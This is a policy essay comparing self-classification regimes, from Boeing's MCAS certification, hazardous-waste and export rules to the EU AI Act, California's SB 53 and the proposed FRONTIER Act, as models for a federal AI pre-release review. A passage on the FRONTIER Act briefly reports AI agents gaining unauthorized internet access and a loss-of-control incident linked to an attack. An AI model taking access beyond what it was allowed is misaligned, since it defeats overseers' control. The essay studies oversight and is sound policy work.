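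The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted farther forward, which changed how it handled. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to compensate. When a sensor indicated that the nose was too high, MCAS could push the nose down by moving the horizontal tail, without a command from the pilots. It relied on one sensor at a time. False readings led it to push the nose down repeatedly on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people.

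Democratic staff of the House transportation committee published their final report on the aircraft in September 2020. It quotes minutes of a 2013 meeting at which Boeing employees worried that presenting MCAS as a new function could have a "greater certification and training impact". They planned to keep using the name MCAS internally but describe the software to outsiders as an addition to Speed Trim, a system already on older 737s.

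Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if pilots needed simulator training to move to the MAX. Boeing couldn't avoid certification itself, but closer scrutiny of MCAS could have raised c in the inequality considerably.

The Transportation Department's inspector general reported in June 2020 that, because Boeing presented MCAS as a modification of an existing system that would activate only in limited conditions, the FAA didn't make it an area of emphasis or review it in detail during certification. The agency gave more attention to features that seemed more novel, such as the engines.

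### The hazard rating

Boeing also rated how dangerous a malfunction would be. The usual scale runs from "minor" through "major" and "hazardous" to "catastrophic", and each step requires a more reliable design. As a rough guide, a major failure should occur at most once in 100,000 flight hours and a catastrophic one at most once in a billion. For a fleet that flies a million hours a year, that means at most ten major failures a year and one catastrophic failure in a thousand years. The design must also ensure that no single broken part can cause a catastrophic failure.

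Boeing rated an unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as major, two steps below catastrophic. That rating helped justify relying on one sensor. Boeing based the rating on the assumption that pilots would recognize and respond to the problem within about four seconds. According to the House report, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012 and had considered the outcome catastrophic.

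In 2016 Boeing increased the amount MCAS could move the tail at one time from 0.6 degrees to 2.5 degrees, so that the software could also work at lower speeds. The inspector general found that Boeing didn't send the FAA certification documents detailing the change. The FAA's flight test staff knew about it, but key certification engineers and the officials responsible for pilot training said they didn't. In the spring of 2016, the FAA had agreed to Boeing's request to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

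The FAA therefore shares the responsibility. Some of its employees had information that others needed, and it had delegated work to people who were under pressure. In a 2016 Boeing survey cited in the House report, 39% of the authorized employees who responded perceived undue pressure. After the first crash, the FAA estimated that the MAX could have about 15 more fatal accidents over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed the software. It let the aircraft keep flying, and the second crash came about three months later.

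Boeing maintained that it had followed the FAA's requirements, and its four-second assumption was consistent with FAA guidance. The House report argued that if an aircraft model could comply with the rules and still crash twice in five months, the rules needed to change. In January 2021 Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, most of it compensation for airlines, to resolve a criminal charge that it had conspired to defraud the FAA officials who evaluated pilot training.

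### The 2020 reforms

The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which Congress passed in December 2020, requires manufacturers of large airliners to give the FAA details of any system that can change the aircraft's flight path without a command from the crew. This applies whatever hazard rating the manufacturer has given the system, so rating a system like MCAS as only "major" doesn't exempt it. Manufacturers also have to report later changes to this information.

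By law, the FAA can't delegate the review of a critical design feature until it has examined and validated the assumptions about how people will react. The law also gives the agency more control over which company employees act on its behalf and forbids managers from interfering with those employees.

It is hard to tell from accident statistics whether this has worked, because fatal airliner crashes are rare. In February 2024, an expert panel that the law created found that Boeing had reorganized its certification unit in a way that reduced opportunities for interference, but that managers could still retaliate against authorized employees, for instance when setting their pay.

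### AI models compared with aircraft

The MAX case is most relevant after an AI developer comes forward. Officials with 30 days and a limited number of experts have to decide what to test. If the developer describes a model as a small update to one that officials have already examined, they may test it lightly. The description could be accurate when the developer first gives it and wrong by the time of release, as happened when Boeing increased MCAS's authority to four times the original level.

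AI developers may also rely on assumptions like Boeing's four-second one. A developer may rate a model as low-risk because it expects the model's safeguards to stop criminals, or its own staff to notice when an agent misbehaves. Reviewers who accept the rating also accept that expectation, so they need to know what it is and test it themselves. They also need to share what they learn, which could be difficult if no single office runs the program.

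The aviation ratings themselves would be hard to copy. An aircraft has a known list of systems, trained pilots and decades of data on how often parts fail. Nobody can calculate a comparable failure rate per hour for a general-purpose AI model, because people use it for so many different tasks and some users try to make it do harm.

The FAA also has much more power. It can refuse to certify an aircraft and can ground one already flying, as it did with the MAX in March 2019. Investigators examine every major crash and publish their findings. The AI order provides no such powers or investigators. A duty to disclose dangerous features, regardless of the company's own rating, would be worth copying, but Congress would have to impose it.

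## Hazardous waste and exports: self-classification backed by penalties

Since 1980, American businesses have had to decide for themselves whether their waste is hazardous. A business that gets this wrong breaks the law, whether or not the waste harms anyone. Exporters face a similar rule when they decide whether a product needs a license. Both systems rely on self-designation, as the food system does for GRAS ingredients, but the government backs these two with inspections and penalties.

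### How a business classifies its waste

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Hazardous waste determination and recordkeeping* (2025) sets out how a business classifies its own waste. The business first checks whether the rules exclude the waste. If they don't, it compares the waste with official lists of chemicals and industrial processes. It then has to check whether the waste has hazardous properties, such as being toxic or catching fire easily. The business can rely on what it knows about its materials and processes, but if that isn't enough for an accurate answer, it has to test the waste.

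Suppose a workshop produces a liquid waste that isn't on any list but contains 7 milligrams of chromium per liter. The limit is 5, so the waste is hazardous. If the workshop added an equal amount of clean water, the concentration would fall to 3.5, but the total amount of chromium would stay the same. The regulation therefore requires businesses to classify waste at the point where they produce it, before any mixing or dilution, and again whenever the waste may have changed.

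An AI program would need similar rules for safeguards that a developer adds before a test and for training that continues after it.

According to the *Hazardous Waste Generator Improvements Rule* (2016) from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), guessing doesn't count as knowledge, and a business can't assume its waste is harmless until an official says otherwise. If it sends a sample to a laboratory, it has to treat the waste as hazardous until the results arrive. It is still responsible for the classification if it relies on a consultant or supplier.

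Businesses that produce more than a very small amount of hazardous waste must keep records supporting their determinations for at least three years after they last send the waste for treatment, storage or disposal. The smallest producers must also classify their waste, but the list of their duties in the eCFR, the government's online edition of the regulations, omits the recordkeeping paragraph. EPA's 2016 estimates put these smallest producers at more than 80% of all hazardous waste producers.

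### How often businesses get it wrong

EPA estimated in the 2016 rule that between 20% and 30% of businesses failed to classify their waste correctly, as required. Much of the research on the problem is in EPA's *Hazardous Waste Determination Program Evaluation* (2013), by the consulting firm Industrial Economics. The evaluation found relevant violations in 2,887 of 8,405 federal inspections over ten years, or 34%.

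That figure probably overstates the problem. Inspectors often chose sites where they expected to find violations, and some apparently recorded a classification violation by default when a site had many other problems. The category also included missing identification numbers.

Businesses that produced small quantities of waste had violations in 32% of inspections, compared with 24% for large producers. Both rates are below the overall figure, so the remaining inspections must have found violations much more often, but the evaluation doesn't break them down. Among the industries it examined, makers of printed circuit boards had the highest rate, at 46%, while hospitals had a rate of 30%.

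State inspections of randomly chosen businesses found better results. In eight states, between 86% and 100% of small producers had identified all their hazardous waste. Among auto body shops, 81% had done so in a group of Midwestern states and 73% in Washington, but only 36% passed in Delaware.

Most states asked whether a business had identified all its hazardous waste, while Delaware's inspectors asked the harder question of whether its determination was complete and accurate. A shop can know about every barrel it fills and still mislabel one. Delaware's sample had only 47 shops, so its exact figure isn't very reliable, but the contrast suggests that a self-classification program shouldn't be judged by how many companies have filled in the forms.

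### Why they get it wrong

The consultants also drew on interviews, group discussions and a survey of federal facilities. The most common complaint was that the official lists were hard to apply. According to one group, a used nicotine patch with 80% of its nicotine left wasn't a listed waste, but the foil wrapper it came in was. Some dry cleaners classified their main waste correctly but forgot about lint contaminated with cleaning solvent.

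Many small businesses didn't know they produced hazardous waste. Others relied on product safety sheets, which didn't account for how a material changed during use. Staff turnover made the problem worse, because the person who understood the waste might leave without writing anything down.

Some errors were less innocent. A federal adviser said that many large firms misused exclusions to avoid classifying waste as hazardous, and one waste producer admitted that "a lot of us don't care until we get into trouble." Waste contractors could win customers by finding that their waste was harmless and quoting a low price. Suppliers had a similar reason to play down the hazards of their products.

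The consultants could interview only a few waste producers without a lengthy approval process, so they relied heavily on regulators, trade associations and advisers. Their account is better evidence of the kinds of mistakes businesses make than of how common each mistake is.

Heavier penalties would mainly address deliberate errors. A dry cleaner that has never considered whether its lint is hazardous waste won't respond to a larger fine it doesn't know about. Colorado tried to reach such businesses by sending self-certification questionnaires to certain industries, and businesses that didn't reply could expect an inspection. Texas required businesses to submit a profile of each waste and audited a random sample of the profiles. Either method could work for AI developers, and Colorado's has the advantage of treating a failure to reply as a reason to investigate.

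### Treating harmless waste as hazardous

A business that is unsure can also treat its waste as hazardous. EPA allows this even when the waste is harmless, calls it "over managing", and says companies have done it for years. Many businesses also follow the rules for large producers all year, even though their waste would put them in a lower category in some months. This saves them from tracking which rules apply.

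EPA can tolerate businesses classifying waste as hazardous when it isn't, because the business pays most of the cost. The waste goes to a more expensive facility than necessary, perhaps to the benefit of a contractor who recommended it, and the public is no less safe. Over-designation in an AI review also takes up officials' time, so a program that encouraged caution would need a quick way to screen out models that clearly don't qualify.

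### What the 2016 rule changed

The rule mostly made existing EPA policy binding. It added the word "accurate" to the duty to classify waste, specified when a business had to classify its waste, and gave examples of acceptable knowledge. It also required all but the smallest producers to identify the official codes for their hazardous waste before shipping it off-site for treatment or disposal. Small producers had to renew their registration every four years, because EPA's records had become unreliable as businesses closed, changed owners or changed category.

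EPA had also proposed that all but the smallest producers keep records when they concluded that a waste was *not* hazardous. This would have helped with a basic problem of self-designation, that companies usually keep no record of a decision to leave something out. EPA dropped the proposal after many organizations objected.

Opponents argued that EPA had no authority over harmless waste and that companies already had a strong incentive to classify their waste correctly. They also said the burden would be too great for shops and laboratories that produce many kinds of waste every day. Supporters replied that inspectors couldn't easily check a decision without a record of it, and that most businesses kept such records anyway.

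EPA rejected the legal objection, saying it had the authority to require the records but chose not to. It agreed that the penalties were significant but pointed out that, given the high rate of noncompliance, not every business was motivated to comply. That is a good answer, and it makes the decision to drop the proposal harder to understand. The best remaining argument for dropping it is the burden on businesses with many kinds of waste.

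EPA still recommends keeping the records, and some states interpret the rules as requiring them. If a suspicious waste has no paperwork, inspectors can require the business to classify it during the inspection, which partly makes up for the missing records.

### Inspections and penalties

EPA and the states it authorizes are supposed to inspect every large producer once every five years, although some states have permission to inspect fewer. No such target applies to smaller businesses. The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of Trends in Resource Conservation and Recovery Act State-Level Enforcement Data* (2026) examined 6,827 large producers outside California and found that inspectors had visited 81% of them between 2020 and 2024. The visited sites produced about 94% of the group's ordinary hazardous waste, so the sites inspectors missed produced less on average.

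The inspectors found at least one violation in 4,661 of 8,800 inspections, or 53%. This figure covers every kind of hazardous waste violation, including ones like a badly stored barrel, so it doesn't show whether the 2016 rule reduced classification errors. Because of the pandemic, EPA also let officials count some off-site reviews as inspections for part of the period.

Few violations led to a fine. Agencies took 5,156 enforcement actions, most of them informal, such as a warning letter, and only 535 included a penalty. The median penalty was $18,750 when EPA led the inspection and $11,999 when a state did.

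The Inspector General's account of the incentive to comply closely matches the earlier inequality. A rough calculation suggests the direct financial threat is small. If about 11% of inspections that find a violation lead to a $12,000 penalty, the average fine per such inspection is around $1,400. Sending hazardous waste to the right facility could easily cost more than that.

But the calculation leaves out a lot. A median doesn't show how large the biggest fines are, and inspectors are supposed to reserve formal action for serious or repeated violations. EPA's policy is to set penalties high enough to leave a company worse off than if it had complied. A company may also have to pay for a cleanup, and its managers can go to prison for knowingly breaking the law. A business that knowingly dumps toxic waste therefore has far more to fear than one with a minor labeling problem.

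Federal enforcement may also become gentler. In December 2025, EPA adopted a "compliance first" policy that emphasizes helping companies follow the rules and deferring to the states. That might help small businesses that find the rules confusing, but businesses that don't care about the rules until they get into trouble have less reason to worry.

### How exporters classify their products

The Export Administration Regulations cover most commercial goods, software and technology that leave the United States. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security publishes a list of products that may need a license, each with a code and a technical description. A machine tool's code, for example, can depend on how precisely the tool positions its cutting head. Covered products that aren't on the list fall into a category called EAR99. They usually don't need a license unless they are going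 to a sanctioned country or a restricted buyer, or will be put to a prohibited use.

The exporter normally chooses the code. If it isn't sure, it can ask the bureau for an official classification at no charge. The regulations give the bureau 14 days to answer, though a difficult request can take longer. A company can rely on the answer only if it described its product accurately, so the procedure doesn't remove an incentive like Boeing's to make new software sound like an old system.

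A company that exports a controlled product without the necessary license can face a civil penalty even if it made an honest mistake. The maximum for each violation is more than $370,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. If a company wrongly decides that a $5 million machine doesn't need a license and ships it, the maximum is $10 million. Only criminal charges require proof that the violation was willful.

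Liability without proof of intent gives a company a reason to find out whether its product is on the list. If ignorance were a defense, an exporter might avoid running a test that could show its product is listed. But a small firm that read the list carefully and misunderstood it is also liable, though officials can take its care into account when they set the penalty.

Export regulators also give credit to companies that report their own violations. Under the department's guidelines, voluntary disclosure generally halves the starting point for a penalty, and minor cases often end with a warning letter or no action. Deliberately deciding not to report a significant violation can count against the company. This is close to the system that Kaplow and Shavell recommended, because a company that finds an old mistake usually does better by reporting it than by waiting for officials to find it.

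Encryption export rules show how the government can give companies less discretion over more sensitive products. An exporter can classify many ordinary encryption products itself, but for some of them it must send the government an annual report listing each product and its classification. The report is due by February 1 and also goes to the NSA. For more sensitive products, such as certain network equipment, the company must submit a classification request and generally wait 30 days before exporting under the relevant exception.

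The export exception for encryption closely resembles the AI review, since both involve the NSA and a 30-day period. But an encryption exporter must submit a sensitive product to use the exception and must give officials a list of many less sensitive ones, while an AI developer doesn't have to submit or list its models.

### The Keysight case

Keysight Technologies, a California company that makes electronic test equipment, sold software that simulated radar and other signals. It treated the software as subject to the Commerce Department's regulations. The State Department, which runs a separate and stricter system for military products, concluded that its own rules applied.

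In August 2021, Keysight agreed to pay $6.6 million to settle charges that it had exported the software without the State Department's permission to several countries, including China and Russia. The department suspended $2.5 million of the penalty on condition that Keysight spend the money on compliance. The company had disclosed the exports voluntarily.

The penalty came under the military rules, not the Export Administration Regulations, but the case concerned the first classification decision any exporter makes, which is whose rules apply. A company could make the same mistake with an AI product if it checked only one agency's definition. The case also shows that a company can be penalized for misclassifying a product even if it reports the mistake itself. It doesn't show how many other exporters have misclassified products without anyone noticing.

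### Five conditions that support self-classification

Five conditions largely explain why the waste and export regimes work as well as they do. Neither regime fully meets all five, and the 2026 federal AI review meets almost none.

| Condition | Hazardous waste | Exports | Federal AI review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published criterion | Yes | Yes | No |
| Duty to classify every product | Yes, for every waste | In effect, for everything a company exports | No |
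| Record of negative answers | Only in some states | Partial | No |
| Inspection | Regular for large producers, rare for many others | Yes, but selective | Possible after release |
| Cost for error | Civil and criminal penalties | Civil penalties without proof of intent; criminal penalties for willful violations | None in the order |

A published criterion lets a company work out whether a rule applies and lets outsiders dispute its conclusion, but the AI threshold is classified. A commentator in *Trump signs executive order for AI testing*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argued that most employees of AI laboratories don't have security clearances, so researchers wouldn't know whether the order covered the model they were training. A developer can ask officials, much as an exporter can request an official classification, but the exporter can read the list first. Publication alone isn't enough,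 since businesses struggled with hazardous waste rules that anyone could read.

A duty to classify every product forces a company to consider whether each one is covered, and EPA doesn't have to persuade a factory to join the waste program. The AI order imposes no such duty. In June, *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (Hale, 2026) reported that the White House was urging Meta to submit its models for review, as OpenAI, Google and others did. A source told Axios that the AI framework depends on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces". That motive is weaker for a developer that doesn't need anything from the government.

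A record of negative answers would let officials check the models that a developer decided not to submit. The hazardous waste and export regimes are weakest on this condition too. EPA decided against requiring such records. Exporters often enter EAR99 in the electronic filing for a shipment, but software that a customer downloads generally doesn't need a filing. For AI, the short notice suggested earlier for unsubmitted models would fill this gap and preserve the reasoning after the person who made the decision had left the company.

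Inspection lets officials find what a company missed or concealed. Unless a developer cooperates, the NSA has to wait until an AI model is on the market, and it can't demand a determination on the spot the way a waste inspector can.

Penalties for misclassification give a company a reason to take classification seriously. The AI order sets none. The export controls on Anthropic's models were costly, but they didn't punish a misclassification under the order, so other developers can't learn from them how to classify a model.

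Joseph Hoefer of Monument Advocacy described the framework to Axios as "a pre-release cooperation mechanism". On that view, comparing it with waste law is slightly unfair. A program can give officials and defenders early access to some powerful models without inspections or fines, though they couldn't be very confident that they had seen every model that matters.

The waste regime had a published criterion, a universal duty, inspections and penalties, and its estimated error rate was still 20% to 30%. The figures also don't show what the rate would be if one of these four conditions were missing. The conditions depend on each other. Heavy penalties would do little good in the AI program while developers had to guess at a secret threshold, so publishing a usable criterion would have to come first.

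## AI laws that limit the developer's choice

The European Union, California and New York have all published the criteria that bring an AI model or company under their laws, but companies are still the first to apply them. The laws differ in what happens when a company applies the criteria incorrectly, and especially in whether an official can add a model that its developer left out.

### The European Union's two triggers

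Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Because this test would be hard to apply directly, the act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations meets it. Article 52 requires the provider to notify the European Commission within two weeks after a model passes that threshold, or after it becomes clear that the model will.

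The provider counts the operations used in training. A common rule of thumb is six times the number of weights in the model times the number of tokens, or pieces of text, in its training data. A model with 100 billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes about 9 × 10^24 operations, a tenth below the threshold. If later training adds 20%, the total rises to 1.08 × 10^25 and the provider has to notify, because the act's threshold applies to cumulative training.

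A provider can argue in its notification that its model poses no systemic risk even though it meets the threshold of 10^25 operations, and the Commission decides whether to accept the argument. The Commission can also designate a model that nobody notified, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. It can weigh evidence such as benchmark results and the number of business users, so it can designate a model below the threshold. The provider can ask for a reassessment after six months, and the Commission must publish a list of the designated models.

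The developer therefore speaks first and the Commission decides. This is roughly the reverse of the American program, where officials can't decide anything before release unless a developer comes forward. But the Commission also can't designate a model until it learns that the model exists. The panel's scientists can examine a model sold in Europe much more easily than one a company uses only for its own research.

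Providers have more freedom under Article 6(3), which concerns AI systems for sensitive uses such as hiring, credit and policing. The act lists these uses as high-risk, but a provider can conclude that its system isn't, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task or prepares material for a person to assess. A program that puts job applications into a standard format might qualify, but not if it also profiles the applicants, because the act always treats listed systems that profile people as high-risk.

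The provider doesn't need permission to use this exemption, but it has to document its reasoning before selling the system and show it to national authorities on request. The authorities can overrule the provider and fine it if it misclassified a system to avoid the rules. The documentation is most useful once an authority has a reason to ask for it. EPA declined to require a similar record when a company decides its waste isn't covered.

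### California and New York

California's SB 53 has two thresholds. A company is a frontier developer if it has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. It is a large frontier developer, with more duties, if it and its affiliates also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. New York's amended RAISE Act uses the same two numbers. In both states the company has the training records and the accounts, so it is the first to know whether it is covered.

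Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025) reports that *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* cautions against thresholds based on a developer's properties, such as its number of employees, because they could miss important companies. The California report says training compute might be the most attractive option. SB 53 partly follows this advice, since a company with little revenue still has some duties if its model passes the compute threshold.

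*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a November study from the Carnegie Endowment, examines how California should carry out SB 53. It describes the law as trusting companies, which have much of the technical expertise, to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while public bodies check what they disclose. A year after the law passed, the study still lists which companies to cover among the design choices that will shape the policy for years. It also recommends building up the state's capacity for outside evaluation and making sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. One of its contributors has since joined Anthropic and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI, which is relevant because the study recommends trusting companies, although it also recommends checking them.

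An official can compare a company's safety report with its conduct, but a company that concludes it is below the thresholds publishes no report. California's attorney general can sue a company that wrongly leaves itself out, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The office first has to suspect that the company trained a model large enough to be covered. It would suspect this much more readily of OpenAI or Google than of a company that trains a model for a few private customers.

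Illinois has the first law in the country to require annual independent safety audits of frontier laboratories, according to Trahan (2026) in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*. An audit can expose a covered company that ignores its own safety policy, but a company that doesn't think it is covered won't hire an auditor.

### The FRONTIER Act's tiers

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23, 2026. The bill (U.S. House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026) covers developers rather than individual products and sorts them into three tiers. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, the compute threshold is 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning. For the two upper tiers, a developer must also pass tests of both revenue and AI spending over the previous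 36 months.

| Tier | Revenue over 36 months | AI spending over 36 months | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | No minimum | Safety report with each new model; incident reports |
| Large | Above $50 million | At least $1 billion | Published safety policy, annual audit, registration |
| Very large | Above $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Continuing assessment by a licensed outside body |

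These tests would select different companies from California's. Suppose two companies have each trained a model above the compute threshold. The first has revenue of $20 million a year and spends $400 million a year of its investors' money on AI. It spends $1.2 billion over three years, so it is large under the federal bill, but its revenue is too low for it to count as large in California. The second has revenue of $600 million a year and spends $200 million a year on AI. It is large in California but not under the federal bill, because it spends only $600 million over three years. A startup funded by investors can build a very powerful model long before it has much revenue, so the spending test suits the purpose better.

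Representative Scott Franklin, a cosponsor, gives a different reason for it in the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). He wants to limit the rules to a handful of companies and leave smaller innovators alone. Both reasons support a test based on spending, but they conflict when a small company builds something dangerous.

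A company would still add up its own spending, but the bill makes the total harder to manipulate. The total is checked on the first day of every month and includes affiliates' spending, so delaying a purchase until January or dividing the work between two subsidiaries should achieve little. However, the bill defines an affiliate as a company that controls another, or is controlled by another, "through an intermediary". Read literally, this excludes a subsidiary that its parent owns directly. A court might well reject that reading, but a committee could remove the doubt by adding the word "directly".

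A large developer would have to register with a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would publish a list of registered companies. The penalty for operating without registration is $10,000 a day, which is small for a company spending hundreds of millions a year. But an unregistered company would probably also lack the required safety policy and audit, and each of those violations can cost up to $1 million a day.

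Unlike the August framework for the federal review, the bill doesn't exempt open models. It lists releasing a model's weights as an example of a substantial modification, which requires a new safety report.

### What officials could correct under the bill

The Under Secretary could raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds but not lower them. The bill requires the Under Secretary to consider improvements in algorithms, which usually let developers reach the same capability with less compute and so are a reason to lower the compute threshold. If a training run of 3 × 10^25 operations produced a model as dangerous as those the bill now covers, officials could not designate it individually, as the European Commission can, and would need a new law to cover it.

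They would have more power over the companies already covered. A very large developer would have to hire an independent verification organization, an outside assessor licensed by the Under Secretary, and give it unredacted records and access to staff. The assessor would report at least every six months and would also examine models that the company uses only internally. The Under Secretary could order an extra assessment at any time, for example after an incident.

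The bill would also have required a report on the Hugging Face attack if the models involved were above the compute threshold. A developer has 72 hours to report a loss of control after it learns enough to reasonably believe one has occurred, whether or not the model is on the market. OpenAI linked its models to the attack on July 20, so its report would have been due by July 23, the day the bill was introduced. A regulator might have argued for an earlier deadline, since one of the company's teams had noticed agents gaining unauthorized internet access in May.

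The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development, release or internal use if the model presented an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as a cyberattack without human oversight. A provisional order would last up to 45 days. A final order would require written findings and last 90 days, and it could be renewed only on new findings. The order would also cover modified versions of the model and, by default, later models trained largely on its outputs. It would therefore cover a new model that the developer distilled from the suspended one, but not one that an unconnected competitor distilled from it.

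The bill also protects developers from officials. If a developer asked for a hearing on a provisional order, the Secretary would have to justify the order there. Until the order became final, a court could review it only on constitutional grounds. Officials couldn't use any other federal power to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This clause might not have prevented the export controls on Anthropic's models in June, because officials could argue that it didn't apply if they described their concern as an ordinary security problem rather than a risk of mass casualties or a billion dollars in damage.

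In return for these federal duties, the bill would bar states from imposing their own on the same subjects. The sponsors' summary names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the targets. A company that counts as large under California's law but not under the federal bill could therefore end up with fewer duties than it has now.

The bill is pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, another cosponsor, was pressing for a committee vote in September and for new language on containing models, according to Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*. Bills expire when a Congress ends, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce this one unless it passes by early January.

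The bill will probably change. On December 1, Trahan wrote that she was updating it to place independent evaluators inside the largest laboratories, require reports of near misses, and let the government order specific corrections or pause a model whose developer failed to control catastrophic risk. None of these changes would let officials add a developer that fell below the thresholds. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, written the day after the midterm elections, Hashim (2026) expected a stronger bill to pass within the first few months of 2027, with mandatory testing and approval for the most powerful models. That was a quick forecast, and it depends on President Trump signing the bill.

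### The case for self-designation

The case for leaving the decision with developers rests on four premises:

1. Developers learn what a model can do before anyone else does.
2. Fixed thresholds go out of date.
3. Agencies lack the staff and legal power to decide for themselves.
4. Compulsion makes companies less candid.

If all this is true, the argument goes, officials who try to decide which models the program covers will act too late, use the wrong numerical threshold and get less honest information than if they had asked developers to volunteer it.

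Developers usually do learn about capabilities first, and Ziosi gives their expertise as a reason for California's approach. But early knowledge only justifies requiring a company to report first, and doesn't justify making its decision final. Tax authorities can audit taxpayers even though taxpayers know their own income first. The argument from early knowledge is weaker for compute and spending, which an accountant or engineer with access to the records could verify without understanding the model. Even for capabilities, people within a company learn things at different times, as OpenAI's slow discovery of the Hugging Face attack showed.

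The history of the supercomputer threshold supports the premise that numerical thresholds become outdated. A developer using its own judgment could, in principle, bring a dangerous model into the program even if it fell outside an outdated threshold. But labels that companies interpret for themselves can also become outdated, as the "current" frontier in the 2023 White House commitments did.

Revising the threshold, the usual reply to this objection, works only if the law lets officials move it in both directions and they notice the problem in time. The European Commission can change its threshold and can designate a model below it, so this is a fairly good reply in Europe. It fails for the FRONTIER Act as introduced, because the bill's thresholds can only rise. Even in Europe, a revised threshold will still be a proxy, and the rules will still miss a small model that nobody outside its developer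 has heard of.

The premise about agencies combines two problems, a lack of legal power and a shortage of staff. Agencies shouldn't act as if they had power they lack, but that is no argument against a law that would give it to them. The staff shortage is a stronger objection, because an agency can't recruit hundreds of experts in model evaluation just by being told to by Congress, and AI companies compete for the same people. Inside Global Tech notes that California's working group had the same concern about whether governments could monitor the reports they would receive.

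Licensing outside assessors doesn't fully solve this, at least for the next few years. The FRONTIER Act requires an annual report on whether enough assessors exist and whether they are independent of the industry. Very large developers wouldn't have to hire one until at least a year after the first assessor with room for a client was licensed. The Act's drafters evidently weren't sure the market would be ready.

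A better reply is to set a threshold that officials can check more easily. They can use a company's accounts to check whether it spent $1 billion, but they need experts and a good test to decide whether a model is dangerous. If the threshold is based on compute or spending, a small office can check who is covered and keep its few experts for evaluating models. This doesn't work for the federal review, because its threshold is a score on a classified test.

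The premise about candor has more support than critics of self-designation tend to admit. Karnofsky's account of the pressure at Anthropic suggests that severe consequences can distort a company's own measurements. OpenAI rated its models under its voluntary policy but not under its SB 53 document. It may only have wanted to avoid duplicate work, but the omission is also consistent with lawyers becoming more careful about anything a court might read.

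Lawmakers can reduce this pressure. The FRONTIER Act keeps incident reports confidential, and its ban on false statements in safety reports exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time. A law can also punish developers more heavily for failing to report than for reporting something worrying. A voluntary program gets no candid reports from developers that don't join.

Good-faith exemptions don't help when a developer avoids running a test that could bring its model under the rules. Covering companies by compute or spending does help, but a small company that is dangerous only because of its model's capabilities will be below those thresholds. The premise about candor still holds for that company.

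Even if all four premises were true, they would show only that the developer should classify its model first, not that nobody else should be able to correct the classification. Most of the trouble with the federal program before release comes from not letting anyone else correct it. EU law accepts that developers know the most about their models but still lets the European Commission overrule them.

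### A signed declaration for every large model

The simplest fix is to require developers to send officials a short signed form for every model above a compute threshold, say 10^25 operations, that they don't submit for review. The form would identify the exact weights and give the compute used, the scores on the developer's hacking tests and the reason the developer thinks the model isn't covered. A developer that hadn't run any tests would have to state that on the form. The requirement would also apply to open models and models that the company doesn't plan to release.

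If ten developers each filed six declarations a year, and each declaration took 40 hours at $200 an hour, the whole industry would pay $480,000 a year. The larger cost would be legal, because a signed form could become evidence in a lawsuit. Companies would respond with vague wording, so the form should ask mostly for numbers.

Officials could ask for these declarations now, as a condition of the testing agreements or in government contracts. Even a voluntary declaration would give them some assurance, because knowingly making a false statement to federal officials about something important to their work is already a crime. Officials would need legal authority to require a declaration from an unwilling developer. President Biden's 2023 order on AI relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, to demand reports on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Trump revoked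 that order in January 2025. A new statute would be harder to challenge in court and harder for a new president to undo.

### A published list

Unlike the European list, which names models, the FRONTIER Act's list would name companies. It would be cheap to maintain, and fees under the bill would cover the cost. It would reveal little, since people already know roughly who the largest developers are. If a company wasn't on the list, a customer or journalist could ask why.

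A list of models would be more useful to customers, but also to competitors and thieves. Publishing it a few months late would make it less useful to competitors and thieves, but many customers would already have chosen a model by then. The agencies could publish the names of participating companies today if the companies agreed. Publishing the names over their objections could conflict with the confidentiality the order offers, so a statute authorizing it would be safer.

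### Official power to add a model

This repair most directly addresses under-designation. An official with good evidence that an unsubmitted model met the criterion could add it, and the developer would then have the same duties as if it had submitted the model itself.

The main drawback of a power to add models is that officials could abuse it. Anthropic's treatment in June is a reason to worry about officials who can act against a company without a published standard. The power would therefore need written reasons, a deadline and an appeal, much like the FRONTIER Act's safeguards for emergency orders. These safeguards would take staff time, and a developer with good lawyers could use them to delay.

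Under the executive order, the label carries no duties, even if the NSA applies it to a model on the market. Only a statute could give the label consequences or give officials access to a model before release.

### Random checks

Declarations would be more reliable if developers expected officials to check a few of them. If officials received 60 declarations a year and fully tested 12 chosen at random, a developer with one false declaration would have a 20% chance of being caught, assuming the test always works. A developer with three would have about a 50% chance of being caught at least once. At $500,000 per test, the checks would cost $6 million a year.

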